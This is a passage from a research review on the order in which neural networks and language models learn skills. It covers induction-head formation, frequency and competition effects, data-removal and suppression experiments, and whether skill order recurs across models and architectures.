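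Muşat and colleagues proved that when training is restricted to these three strengths, copying always reaches one half first, then matching, then previous-token attention. Information passes through the finished circuit in the reverse order. The time for copying grows in proportion to N, and the times for the other two grow with N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time the circuit takes to form.

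The 50% plateau in Singh and colleagues' network partly resembles the first of these stages. The network had learned to answer with one of the labels in the sequence, but not to pick the correct one. Unlike in that stage, however, its first-layer heads were contributing directly to the answers. The proof also assumes that all weights start at zero and that each layer has one head, so networks with many heads and random starting weights may not follow the same order. Still, the proof shows that a part used early in a computation need not be learned early.

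### Earlier circuits that the final one doesn't need

Some networks pass through several circuits before they reach the final one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained to predict the next token of a sequence in which each token depends on the one before. They first gave every token the same probability, then predicted tokens according to how often each had appeared in the sequence, and finally switched quickly to counting which token tended to follow which. The researchers found evidence that the simpler solutions delayed the final one rather than helping it form.

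Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a task that copying alone can't solve. There are three sets of rules, and each assigns a label to every item differently. The network sees four items with their labels, all following the same rules, and then a new item whose label it must give. It has to work out from the examples which rules apply. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this in three jumps, each with its own circuit:

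| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Attends to the new item | Attends to the new item |
| About 75% | Attends to the labels in the examples | Attends to the new item |
| 100% | Joins each item to its label | Attends to the joined pairs |

The first circuit relies on memory, so it can recall an item's three possible labels but must guess among them. The second ignores which label goes with which item, and it may seem odd that this helps at all. Suppose that there are only two sets of rules and that no two items share a label. The new item then has two possible labels, and if one of them already appears in the examples, it belongs to a different item and must be wrong. With K items in total and four examples, the expected accuracy works out as

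accuracy = ½ + 2/(K − 1)

This gives 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Networks that the researchers restricted to this circuit matched the formula closely.

The final circuit did not need the earlier ones. When Minegishi and colleagues made the items vary so much that they were hard to memorise, the network skipped both earlier stages. It also appeared to skip the second stage when there were 128 or more items, although the formula suggests that this stage would then add too little accuracy to be easy to see. The three stages came in a regular order under the standard settings because the network could reach the first two solutions sooner.

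A smooth accuracy curve can hide changes of this kind. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose without clear jumps. One head kept to the memory circuit, while the other developed towards the final circuit, passing through the label-based circuit around step 30,000 with no visible change in the accuracy curve.

### The circuit in larger models

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads at up to ten checkpoints from each of three language models with about a billion active weights. Pythia had at least three strong induction heads by about 6 billion training tokens, OLMoE by 20 billion and OLMo by 23 billion, each about 2% of training or less. At 1.1 billion tokens, Pythia's strongest induction head gave the correct token about 4 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. By 6.3 billion tokens, this had risen to 172 times.

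These results can't establish the order in which the parts form. The checkpoints are far apart, and the first one available for OLMoE comes at 20 billion tokens, when the circuit already exists. An induction head may need only one or two previous-token heads, but Xu recorded when each model had 30. OLMo reached that number only at 117 billion tokens, long after its induction heads appeared. This doesn't mean that the induction heads came before the first previous-token heads.

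The heads that perform induction keep changing during training. The heads that formed the first induction circuit and those in the final one overlapped by only about a third. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost entirely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. Some former induction heads began to attend to the first token of the text, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others began to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing one of these still lowered accuracy on an induction test by about three percentage points, when the whole model scored only 4–5%. Each model had a single training run, so what happened to any particular head may be chance, but the set of induction heads changed in all three models.

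The suddenness of the jump doesn't seem to come from the data the model reads at that moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential examples from well before or after the transition also worked in place of those read during it, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples in that window.

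The model needs repeated patterns throughout training. *Patterning* (2026) changed how much certain tokens counted towards the loss. Suppressing the tokens that complete a repeated pattern almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving them extra weight made the heads form earlier and work better. Both results fit a circuit whose parts improve gradually until together they make a visible difference.

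### Transplanting the circuit

Clamping supplies an idealised part in a small network. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) instead moved real parts between language models with 127 million weights. They studied pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on other data before the main training. After this phase, they replaced everything tied to particular tokens, including the vocabulary, then trained the model on new English text.

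Training on ordinary text in the first phase gave models a large head start. After 10 million words of the main training, the best models first trained on English had 45% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss) than models that began from random weights. First-phase training on German lowered it by 35% and on Turkish by 37%, so most of the benefit didn't come from knowing English. The advantage correlated with the strength of the induction heads, so the induction circuit was a plausible cause.

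To test this, the researchers copied selected parts of an English-trained donor model into a model with random weights, and trained it on 30 million words. They then compared its improvement with that of the full donor:

| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Two previous-token and four induction heads | 15% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
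| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer, two previous-token and four induction heads | 79% |

The first layer and the six heads had a far larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as we would expect from parts that depend on each other. The opposite test gave a consistent result. When the researchers replaced the donor's whole circuit with random weights, only 6% of the advantage remained.

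The usual two-head description leaves out a constant signal that the first layer's neuron block adds at every position. This signal helps a previous-token head attend to the position just before, whatever token is there. When Fittschen and colleagues silenced the block, one such head's attention to the previous token fell from 99% to 3%, and an induction head's attention to the right token fell from 70% to 3%. Replacing the block's output with its average, which keeps only the constant signal, preserved both heads' attention. The constant signal is therefore a prerequisite by mechanism, although it carries no information about the text.

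The previous-token heads gave a much larger head start than the induction heads when the researchers transplanted each set with the first layer. This resembles the clamping result, in which a finished first-layer computation greatly shortened the transition. The transplant result is weaker evidence about the circuit, because perplexity measures prediction in general and previous-token heads may help with things other than induction.

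The copied weights might also have helped by carrying over some hidden knowledge of language, or by being easier to train from. The researchers therefore built the circuit by hand, using measurements of the donor but none of its weights. A randomly initialized model with this artificial circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a model with no head start. The circuit's function was enough to explain the whole advantage at that point, at least in this one small architecture.

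In longer runs, most of this advantage disappeared once the models that started from random weights formed their own induction circuits, after about 15 to 30 million words. After 300 million words, the English-trained donor was less than 1% ahead, which is within the variation between runs. Supplying the circuit made the gain come earlier but had almost no effect on how well the model predicted text by the end of training.

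## How can dependence be told from mere order of learning?

For most skills, unlike the induction circuit, researchers have only test scores from a series of checkpoints, which show that a network learned one skill before another. Two unrelated skills can produce the same curves as two dependent ones, so these scores don't establish that the later skill needed the earlier one, even if it began to improve just as the earlier one was finished.

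### Independent skills can wait for each other

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent sparse parity tasks with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, not the ten times we might expect from a gradient a tenth of the size. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after finishing the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

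The likely cause is the training method. Liu and colleagues used Adam, which can make the gradients of the two tasks interfere with each other. Plain gradient descent adds the gradients together, so a large gradient from one task doesn't shrink the contribution of the other. The interference is easier to analyse in sign gradient descent, a special case of Adam that moves every weight by the same small amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the common task has a much larger gradient, it determines the direction for almost every weight, so the rare task has little influence. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient nearly vanishes and the rare task determines the direction. The steps are as large as before, so the network then learns the rare task at full speed.

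Liu and colleagues describe this competition with what they call the resource model. Let u be the share of a skill that the network has not yet learned, which starts at 1 and falls to 0, and let p be the skill's frequency. For skill i,

duᵢ/dt = −η · pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

The numerator is the size of the skill's gradient, and the denominator is the sum of the gradient sizes for all skills plus a constant N₀ for effort lost to noise. Each skill therefore progresses in proportion to its share of the total. If nothing is lost (N₀ = 0), the shares add up to one, and the total amount left to learn falls at a constant rate. Learning two skills then takes twice as long as learning one, however rare the second skill is.

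Solving the equation for two skills with N₀ = 0, and counting a skill as learned at 90%, gives these ratios between the learning times of the rare skill and the common one:

| Frequency of the rare skill (common skill = 1) | Plain gradient descent | Resource model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2.1 |

Simulations of an idealised network gave a similar result. The delay grew in proportion to rarity under plain gradient descent and levelled off at a factor of two under sign gradient descent, with Adam in between.

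Skills compete in this way only if they share weights. The researchers trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. Ordinary networks clearly learned to square the common number first, but networks with a separate part for each number did not. An order that disappears when skills stop sharing weights is probably due to competition. This check is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how to divide one in advance into a separate part for each skill.

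### Frequency alone can set the order

An earlier theory left out competition as well as dependence. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, which they called quanta. The network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They assumed that the k-th most common quantum is useful in a share of the training examples proportional to

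1/kᵅ⁺¹

After the network has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to 1/nᵅ. This curve is smooth, so the theory explains how the average loss can fall steadily even though individual skills appear suddenly.

One test of the idea used multitask sparse parity. Each of the task's 500 subtasks is to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and extra control bits identify the subtask. With α set to 0.4, the tenth most common subtask appeared about 25 times less often than the most common one, and the hundredth about 630 times less often. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

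Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the timing for this task. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, as in the two-component product model. Every input belongs to only one skill, so the skills don't affect each other. The learned share R of skill k at time t is

Rₖ(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/Rₖ(0) − 1) · exp(−c pₖ t))

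Here Rₖ(0) is the starting share and c is the same constant for all skills. If all skills start at the same strength, they follow the same S-shaped curve, and a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

The researchers set the constant using a network trained on a single skill, then predicted when a two-layer network trained on five skills would learn each one. The predictions closely matched the times when the skills emerged, although the real network took longer to perfect them because its neurons learned at different speeds. A transformer's learning times for the five skills also followed the predicted relationship with frequency.

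Nam and colleagues predicted a series of sudden gains in capabilities that had no prerequisites among them. Even a successful forecast based on a regular learning order is therefore weak evidence that one capability depends on another.

It is less clear how well the quantization model describes language. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several. Borrowing from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if it relies on one quantum and polygenic if it relies on many. They also tried to find quanta by grouping tokens on which a small model had similar gradients. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

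Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that treating quanta as independent was a limitation and that a hierarchical dependency graph might be more realistic. Liu and colleagues made the same criticism in their 2026 study of composite tasks, which also measured the order of skills in open language models.

### Changing the frequencies

A skill can come late because it is rare, or because it is hard to learn until another skill is in place. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine both causes in one approximate formula:

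time to learn a skill ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Demand for a skill is the share of examples that require it. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. Raising a number to the eighth power might be hard for a network to learn directly but much easier after it has learned to square, since squaring three times gives the eighth power.

We can separate the two causes by changing the frequencies but not the tasks. Minniti and colleagues built pairs of tasks that they call parents and children. A parent task is to compute the parity of a few bits. Its child task is to combine the parent's answer with another parity, giving 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The parent is a prerequisite of the child by design.

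When child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the networks learned the parents first. When child questions were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first. Each setting had only three runs, but the reversal shows that a network doesn't have to master the parent before it can learn the child. Someone who had seen only the first setting might have wrongly concluded that the parent was a prerequisite.

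The combining rule makes the child task easier to start learning. If the child's own parity is 0, the answer is 1 whatever the parent's answer is. A network that has learned only this parity can therefore determine the answer in half of the cases. In a related experiment, the loss on one such task plateaued at almost exactly the level expected from learning this parity alone.

The networks that learned children first may still have computed the parent's parity internally before they could answer questions about it, and test scores can't rule this out. But a reconstruction of the loss that treated each child as a separate task fitted these runs better than one that built the children on their parents, which suggests that the networks had found a more direct way to compute the children.

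The case for dependence is stronger if a network still learns the components first when the composite task is much more common. Liu and colleagues simulated this by adding dependence to their resource model. They multiplied a skill's rate of progress by a factor that should stay small until the network has learned the skill's prerequisites. In a chain of three skills, the first was the rarest and the last was the most common, but the model still learned them in the order of the chain. These simulations start from a known dependency graph and produce learning curves. Liu and colleagues describe the reverse, inferring the graph from the curves, as extremely challenging.

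### Removing the components from the training data

A more direct test is to leave the supposed prerequisite out of the training data. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) did this in *On the creation of narrow AI* to find out when developers can train a specialised model without first teaching it a broad range of skills. In their task, compositional multitask sparse parity, each input has 64 random bits and four control bits. Each control bit stands for a component task, which asks for the parity of four particular random bits, and no two component tasks share a bit. When all four control bits are on, the network has to give the parity of all 16 bits used by the component tasks.

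Of 40 networks trained on the 16-bit task and all four component tasks, 27 learned the 16-bit task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the 16-bit task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

Every batch had 2,000 examples of the 16-bit task, and the mixed batches had another 8,000 examples of its components. For the same total number of examples, the networks trained without the components therefore saw five times as many examples of the 16-bit task, but they still failed to learn it. The component tasks clearly meet the definition of prerequisites by learning, since adding them greatly reduced the total amount of data needed to learn the 16-bit task.

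This is probably because a parity of 16 bits is also a parity of four parities. The 16 bits contain an odd number of ones exactly when an odd number of the four groups do. A network that has learned the components only needs to combine four values, while one that hasn't must find all 16 bits at once. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Learning a parity directly becomes exponentially slower as the number of bits grows, even though gradient descent doesn't try these sets one by one.

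If this explanation is right, a second hidden layer should help, because the first can compute the four parities and the second can combine them. The researchers compared three kinds of network, all trained with the components:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Adjustable values | Networks that learned the 16-bit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 128 | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| One | 128 | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
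| One | 361 | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

The gap between 27 and 19 could be partly chance, but the networks with two hidden layers also learned much faster. The wider network with one hidden layer had about as many parameters and still learned more slowly, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from size.

Networks with one hidden layer also learned faster with the components than without them, even though they had no second hidden layer to combine the four parities. The components must therefore also help in another way, perhaps by showing the network which 16 bits matter. Replacing the components with a different question about the same bits, such as whether most of them are ones, could test this.

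The experiment shows only that learning the 16-bit task alone takes far more than the 2 billion examples allowed, not that it is impossible. Even with the components, 13 of the 40 networks failed.

Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that the effect may be weaker in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars, for example, don't need to be trained on a broad collection of text. A parity is also an extreme case because a partial solution doesn't improve predictions at all. If a network can improve its predictions by learning part of a task, it should depend less on separate practice with the components.

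Any extra task might help a network, so it is useful to compare related tasks with unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment. A network received 32 bits and had to give the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of bits 1 to 4. It began to learn the four-bit parity just after it had perfected the other two.

This could have been another domino effect, since a parity of four bits has a smaller gradient at first than a parity of two. The researchers therefore replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8. The new task was just as hard and had the same competition for weights, but the two smaller tasks were no longer parts of it. The network took much longer to learn it. Competition alone can't explain this difference, so the related tasks must have helped. As in the 16-bit experiment, they could have helped by providing useful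 intermediate results or by showing which bits mattered.

### Suppressing a structure during training

Removing data works only if the supposed prerequisite has its own training examples. An attention pattern, for example, has none. Researchers often study such parts by ablation, which means removing or silencing part of a network to see what changes. Ablating a part of a finished network can show that the network now relies on it, but not that the network needed it to learn.

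Ablation can also suggest a dependence between unrelated skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two composite parity tasks that shared no components, and found that some neurons mattered for both. Silencing those neurons would damage both skills, although neither was a component of the other.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, instead intervened during training. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in words hidden from a text. As BERT trains, some of its attention heads begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure. It appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps.

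Soon afterwards, accuracy rose sharply on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Each question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

This order suggests that the structure is a prerequisite for grammar, but among 25 finished BERT models with different starting weights, those with stronger syntactic structure did not tend to score higher on grammar. That doesn't rule out dependence, because a model may need only a certain amount of the structure. When the researchers encouraged the structure to form, grammar began to improve before the structure had reached full strength.

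To control the structure, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = loss on hidden words + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The researchers trained three models in each condition for 100,000 steps and measured their performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after a little further training on each task.

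| Syntactic attention structure | Loss on hidden words | Grammar (BLiMP) | Language understanding (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the sharp rise in grammar scores disappeared and the final score was seven points lower. General interference with training from the extra term is probably not the main reason, because promoting the structure raised the loss on hidden words even more than suppressing it did, but left the grammar score unchanged.

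The penalty could still have affected something closely related to the structure. For example, grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty may also have made it harder to use nearby words for other purposes. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause may be something strongly associated with the structure rather than the structure itself. But when they changed when the structure appeared, grammar scores still rose after it, which supports a close connection.

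Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities, but the scores support a weaker claim. Normal models scored 24 points above chance, and models without the structure still scored 17 points above it. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually represents some of these abilities in other ways. The structure therefore seems to be the usual way models learn good grammar, but it seems necessary for only part of it, at least within 100,000 steps.

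When the researchers instead suppressed the structure only briefly, removing the penalty after 3,000 steps, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in normal training. The loss at 100,000 steps was also slightly lower, although this advantage faded with longer training. While the penalty was in place, the models seemed to learn another strategy that relied more on distant words. As this strategy developed, the loss began to fall faster at about step 6,000, earlier than the corresponding fall in normal training.

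The two strategies therefore seem to compete, and a structure learned early can delay another useful one. If the penalty continued well beyond step 6,000, syntactic structure never rose suddenly, even after the researchers removed the penalty. The models did worst when the penalty ended during the change at around step 6,000. The effect of suppressing a part can depend on when the suppression ends, so a single experiment that suppresses it throughout training does not show the full effect.

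### What each kind of evidence shows

The table also includes clamping and transplanting, the methods used on the induction circuit.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observed order | The network learned one skill before another with this mix of data | Whether the later skill needed the earlier one or was just rarer or harder |
| Removal of training data | Practice on a component makes the composite task easier to learn | Whether the network uses the component's output or benefits in some other way |
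| Clamping | A finished part makes the rest faster to learn | Whether the network could have learned the skill without that part |
| Suppression | How well the network learns when a part can't form normally | Whether the intervention affected anything else, and whether longer training would make up the loss |
| Transplanting | A part from one network speeds up learning in another | Which property of the part helps, and whether a different part would work as well |

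## Do language models learn skills in the same order?

A network may learn one skill before another by accident in a single training run. If the same order recurs in models of different sizes, built by different developers from different text, something must be causing it. The cause could be dependence between the skills, but it could also be something else the models share, such as a training objective or a great deal of ordinary English in their training text.

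In a 2026 study of composite tasks, Liu and colleagues examined how far the order recurs across language models. They propose an "implicit curriculum", in which all models learn skills in a similar order that nobody planned, and learn simple skills before the composite ones built from them.

### Ninety-one tasks and ten models

The study used 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string such as "gTpigTHK", capitalising a letter, turning "run" into "running", translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing short sums. The composite tasks chain such operations, for example translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards ("olleh"). The prompt contains worked examples, and only an exactly correct answer counts.

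The ten models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. There were three OLMo-2 models, one OLMo-3 model, four Pythia models, and two models from the LLM360 project, which trained Amber mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training (Pythia's runs stopped at 300 billion). They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

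The models learned to copy first, and they also learned early to answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. Next they learned to change the case of letters, then to produce word forms such as plurals, then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last.

The researchers compared each pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks emerged in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81. Family was not the main influence on how closely two models agreed. For example, the smallest OLMo-2 model, with a billion weights, agreed better with a Pythia model of similar size (0.92) than with the largest OLMo-2 model (0.72).

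These correlations are high, but they partly measure whether the models failed to learn the same tasks, not just the order in which they learned the others. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned into one group at the end of its list. If two models learned the same half of the tasks in unrelated orders and never learned the other half, their rank correlation would still be about 0.86. If they failed to learn the same quarter of the tasks and learned the rest in unrelated orders, it would be about 0.57.

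The agreement also depends on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues tried four definitions on nine of the models:

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

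Liu and colleagues argue that the fixed thresholds are more meaningful, because a weak model that never gets above 20% on a task reaches half of its best score at 10%, when it can hardly do the task. The objection is fair, but the drop may also have another cause. A model with any success on a task eventually reaches 80% of its own best score, so the relative definitions break up most of the group of tasks that neither model learned. The relative difficulty of tasks seems to be quite similar across the models, but the timing of each skill's improvement seems considerably less so.

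### A chain is harder than its links

Liu and colleagues also checked whether composite tasks emerged after their components. In 54 of the 76 cases they report, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three.

It is tempting to conclude that the components usually helped the model to learn the composite, but simple arithmetic would produce the same order without any such help. Suppose that translating a word and capitalising it are unrelated skills. A model does each correctly 80% of the time, and its errors on one are independent of its errors on the other. It then gets both right in

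0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of cases. Both components have just reached the 80% threshold, but the composite is well below it. For the composite to reach 80%, each component has to reach about 89%, and in a chain of three steps each has to reach about 93%. The composite therefore emerges later, even if learning one skill never made another easier to learn.

The errors don't have to be independent for this to happen. If a model can give the right composite answer only when both steps succeed, it cannot be more accurate on the composite than on the weaker step, so the composite can never cross the threshold first. We would expect the 54 cases that fit the hypothesis from any model that solves composites step by step, so they are very weak evidence that one skill is a prerequisite by learning for another.

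The test is even easier to pass because the checkpoints are far apart and a tie counts as respecting the order. Liu and colleagues say the checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Suppose that accuracy on two independent components rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 200 billion tokens. Each component crosses 80% after 160 billion tokens and the composite after 179 billion, a gap of 19 billion, which is about the shorter of the two spacings. If the same rise takes only 20 billion tokens, the gap is less than 2 billion and all three tasks will probably emerge at the same checkpoint. Even a composite that emerged slightly before its components could then pass.

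Comparing accuracy on the composite with the product of the accuracies on its components would be more informative. If the two match throughout training, the model can combine the skills as soon as it has them. If accuracy on the composite stays far below the product, the model still lacks something else, such as a way to pass the result of one step to the next. This happened when Balesni and colleagues' models had learned both facts but answered the combined questions at chance. Neither result would show that the components had sped up learning of the composite. That would require an experiment that changes the training.

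### Composites that came first

The 22 exceptions are more informative than the 54 cases that fit. A model that worked through both steps, as the component tests measure them, could not do better on the composite than on either component. When a composite emerges before one of its components, either the measurement is noisy or the model didn't need that component in the form the researchers tested.

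All three cases in which the composite came before both components involved giving a first letter. In the component test, the model reads a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree" and has to answer "t". In the composite tests, it reads a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", and has to answer "a". Finding the first letter of a single word may be easier than finding the first letter of a phrase.

Several of the composite tasks also have shortcuts. One is to give the first letter of a word's Spanish translation. For "hello" (hola), a model can get this right by copying the first letter of the English word. Another is to reverse a word and give the last letter of the result, which is always the first letter of the original word, so the model doesn't need to reverse anything. A model can therefore get some answers right on these tasks without the skills they were designed to require.

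A second group has since found similar results using the same tasks. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained several small models and kept the 17 tasks on which at least one model reached 80%. Four of these are composites that ask for a single letter, including the reversal composite just described and one that asks for the first letter of a plural. The simple first-letter and reversal tasks are not among the 17, so some of these models passed the composites without passing these components.

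Chance is a less likely explanation. Many of the simple tasks have only 20 questions, and a model that would get 70% right in the long run scores above 80% on 20 questions about 11% of the time. But such luck tends to make a task seem to emerge too early, so for components with few questions it would hide exceptions more often than create them. The first-letter task has 190 questions, so luck affects its score less.

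### Predicting a learning curve from internal activity

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity shows which tasks it learns in similar ways. They gave a model many prompts for one task, kept those it answered correctly, and averaged its internal activity across them at the last token before the answer. This average is called a function vector, a list of numbers that characterises what the model does on that task. They used the whole output of one layer for eight of the nine models in this experiment, and selected attention heads for the largest OLMo-2 model.

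They then hid the learning curve of one composite task and estimated it from the curves of other tasks. Tasks with similar function vectors counted for more. The method, kernel ridge regression, amounts to a weighted sum:

predicted accuracy at time t = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + … + wₙaₙ(t)

Here a₁(t) is the model's accuracy at time t on the first of the other tasks, and so on. The weights w depend only on the function vectors, so they stay the same for the whole run.

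The researchers left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, mostly chains with a reversal, and repeated the procedure for 26 composites. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and predicted accuracy was off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points. One of the best predictions was for translating French into English and capitalising the result, where the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model had an R² of 0.99 and an average error below two points. For translating English into French and capitalising, the R² was only 0.51.

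An R² of this size is less impressive for learning curves than it may sound. R² here is a squared correlation, so it ignores whether the predicted curve is too high or too low throughout. Most learning curves also rise, so even poor predictions correlate with them. For example, if accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% halfway through a run, a prediction that it rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% over the whole run misses the jump completely but still has an R² of 0.75.

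The average error is a better guide. It was about 11 points across the models when the researchers predicted from both simple and composite tasks, but 24 points when they used simple tasks alone, and it rose for every model. (The R² fell for seven of the nine models but rose slightly for the other two, which is possible because it doesn't depend on the height of the curve.) Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something that their components don't capture. The error may also have risen partly because many of the composites are similar to each other. For example, the curve for French to English in capitals is easier to predict from the curve for Spanish to English in capitals than from separate curves for translating and capitalising.

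The method interpolates between curves from the same run, so its predictions are not forecasts of a skill that no checkpoint has yet shown. Estimating the hidden task's accuracy at 500 billion tokens requires the other tasks' accuracies at the same point. It also requires the hidden task's function vector, which comes from correct answers, so the model must already be able to do the task at least some of the time. Developers could still use the tasks to monitor a training run by comparing it with earlier runs.

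### Changing what a model sees first

If the order of skills depended mainly on the details of training, a different start should change it. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues tests this, although that was not its main aim. They trained four models, each with 254 million weights, on about 100 billion tokens of English text. Three of the models first went through pre-pretraining, the short initial phase on other data that Fittschen and colleagues also studied. One trained on formal logical derivations, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, another on formal languages such as nested brackets, and the third on procedures such as sorting. The fourth model had no pre-pretraining.

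The logic model reached an average accuracy of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a first phase. At the end of training, it averaged 87%, compared with 77% for the other model. Yet the two models learned the tasks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Among all six pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. The first phase therefore seems to have affected how fast the model learned the tasks more than the order in which it learned them.

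Each of these correlations covers only 10 to 15 tasks. With 14 tasks, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Cheng and colleagues also had only one full-length run for each kind of training, and some of their tasks had very few questions, including one task with a single question. The result agrees with the larger study but adds little precision.

Changing the order of the training text can affect particular skills. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared planned orders with a random one in models of 14 to 410 million weights. An order based on the variety of verbs raised scores on one test of how English forms questions by about nine percentage points on average, although the largest models gained nothing. An order based on word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. It put computer code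 and repetitive text first, which may have left the models with too little early exposure to sentences that show how such phrases work. These scores come from the end of training, so they don't show whether the models learned skills in a different order. Still, a skill order shared by models trained on randomly mixed text might not hold for a model trained on text in a planned order.

### Different architectures, similar phases

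The order could also come from the transformer architecture. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for broad phases in what models predict instead of testing separate skills. They compared transformers with Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text without standard attention, using 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights.

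At each checkpoint, they compared the probability the model gave to a word with simpler estimates based on the word's overall frequency or on how often it follows the one, two, three or four words before it (n-gram probabilities). All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to resemble overall word frequencies, then moved away from these and towards the probabilities based on longer sequences, and finally changed more slowly.

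The models went through the phases in the same order but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models, using six random seeds for each of the three designs. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of these models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their designs differed.

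This makes the transformer architecture an unlikely cause of the order, at least for these broad phases. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest factor. Their results can be explained without assuming that one phase prepares a model for the next. Short patterns recur more often than long ones, so a model can learn them from less text. Frequency could also explain much of the order that Liu and colleagues found. Their models trained on different mixtures of text, but predicting any large collection of English probably requires copying a word more often than doing multi-step arithmetic.

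The evidence for the other two architectures is limited to models with fewer than 170 million weights that trained on about 2 billion tokens. It does not show whether those architectures learn later skills, such as arithmetic, in the same order as transformers.

### What changes with the random seed

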